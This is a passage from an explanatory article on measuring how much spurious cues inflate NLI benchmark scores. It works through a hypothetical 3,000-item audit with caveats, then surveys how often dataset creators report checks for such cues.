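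### A worked audit of 3,000 items

A hypothetical audit combines these measurements on an NLI test set of 3,000 items with three equally common labels. A hypothesis-only classifier labels 1,800 items correctly. These form the Easy subset, and the other 1,200 form the Hard subset. The auditors then find a word that predicts "contradiction" in 300 of the items. They rewrite those items to remove the word without changing the correct label, then run the full-input model again.

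| Measurement | Correct | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only classifier, all items | 1,800 | 3,000 | 60% |
| Full-input model, all items | 2,640 | 3,000 | 88% |
| Full-input model, Easy items | 1,710 | 1,800 | 95% |
| Full-input model, Hard items | 930 | 1,200 | 77.5% |
| Full-input model, items with the word | 276 | 300 | 92% |
| The same items without the word | 240 | 300 | 80% |

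The hypothesis-only model scored 60%, well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the hypotheses contain cues. But the full model might have compared the premise and hypothesis to answer all 1,710 Easy items it got right, so the 60% does not measure how much cues raised the full model's score.

The 17.5-point gap between Easy and Hard items is more relevant to whether the model relies on cues, because it is measured on the full model. If the model's accuracy on Hard items reflected its true ability, cues would have inflated its total score by 88 − 77.5 = 10.5 points. But mislabelled, misleading and difficult items also end up in the Hard subset. Suppose 60 of the Hard items have wrong labels, and the model answered them all correctly but was marked wrong. Without those items, its Hard accuracy would be 930/1,140, or 81.6%, and the gap would shrink to about 13 points.

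The model gave 36 fewer correct answers without the word, which lowered its total score by 1.2 points (36/3,000). This is the only figure in the table that comes from changing a cue and measuring the effect on the full model's answers, so it is the best estimate of how much that word inflates the score, though it needs several qualifications.

The 36 is a net loss of correct answers. The model might have lost 45 and gained 9 on items where the word had misled it. The word would then have affected at least 54 answers, so the 1.2-point figure would understate how much the model relies on it. With those counts, the 95% interval for the inflation runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 points.

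Some of the 36 losses may also be side effects of the edits. If one in ten edits changed the correct label, as the strict reading of UNMASK's human check suggests, up to 30 of the losses could be errors in the audit. The auditors should therefore have people relabel the edited items and make control edits that keep the word. If the model loses 9 correct answers under the control edits, the estimate falls to 27 items, or 0.9 points.

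The estimate leaves out other cues. The auditors could repeat the procedure for each one, but they could not add up the results. If a hypothesis contains both "nobody" and "sleeping", either word may be enough for the model to answer "contradiction". Removing either word alone would then have no effect, even though removing both would.

Finally, the audit tests a model trained with the cue on items that lack it. A model trained without the cue might have learned to answer some of the 36 items by reading them, so the drop in accuracy may overstate how much the cue added. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with planted digits, making the digits random lowered the network's accuracy by more than twice as much as the useful digits had raised it. The gap is probably smaller in an audit like this one, because random digits actively mislead a model and a missing word does not. Retraining without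 the cue would measure the gap, but it would no longer test the same model.

### How often dataset makers run such checks

Few makers of early NLI and reading-comprehension datasets reported even the first step. Schlegel and colleagues found no information on possible spurious correlations for 46 of 96 datasets, even counting checks that other researchers published later. (Elsewhere, the survey gives the totals as 45 and 95.) Four papers in 2018 and five in 2019 reported partial-input baselines or correlations in their own new data. These figures predate chatbots, so they are weak evidence of current practice.

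Newer reviews cover broader practices. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks, and 23% reported no quality control. Several of these took questions from human exams and assumed they were of high quality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

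A paper could meet either review's criteria without testing for cues, for example by having people check the answers or by using realistic tasks, so the share that tested for spurious correlations may be much lower. Bean and colleagues also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which can carry old cues into a new test. They found that 31.2% included items written by language models, whose NLI hypotheses have had stronger cues than those written by people.

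Cost is a poor reason to skip these checks. Schlegel and colleagues recommend reporting partial-input baselines with every new dataset because they are simple and cheap. The later steps have also become affordable. Ravuru and Srivastava paid $9.54 in model fees to find UNMASK's patterns in MNLI and generate all the edited pairs.
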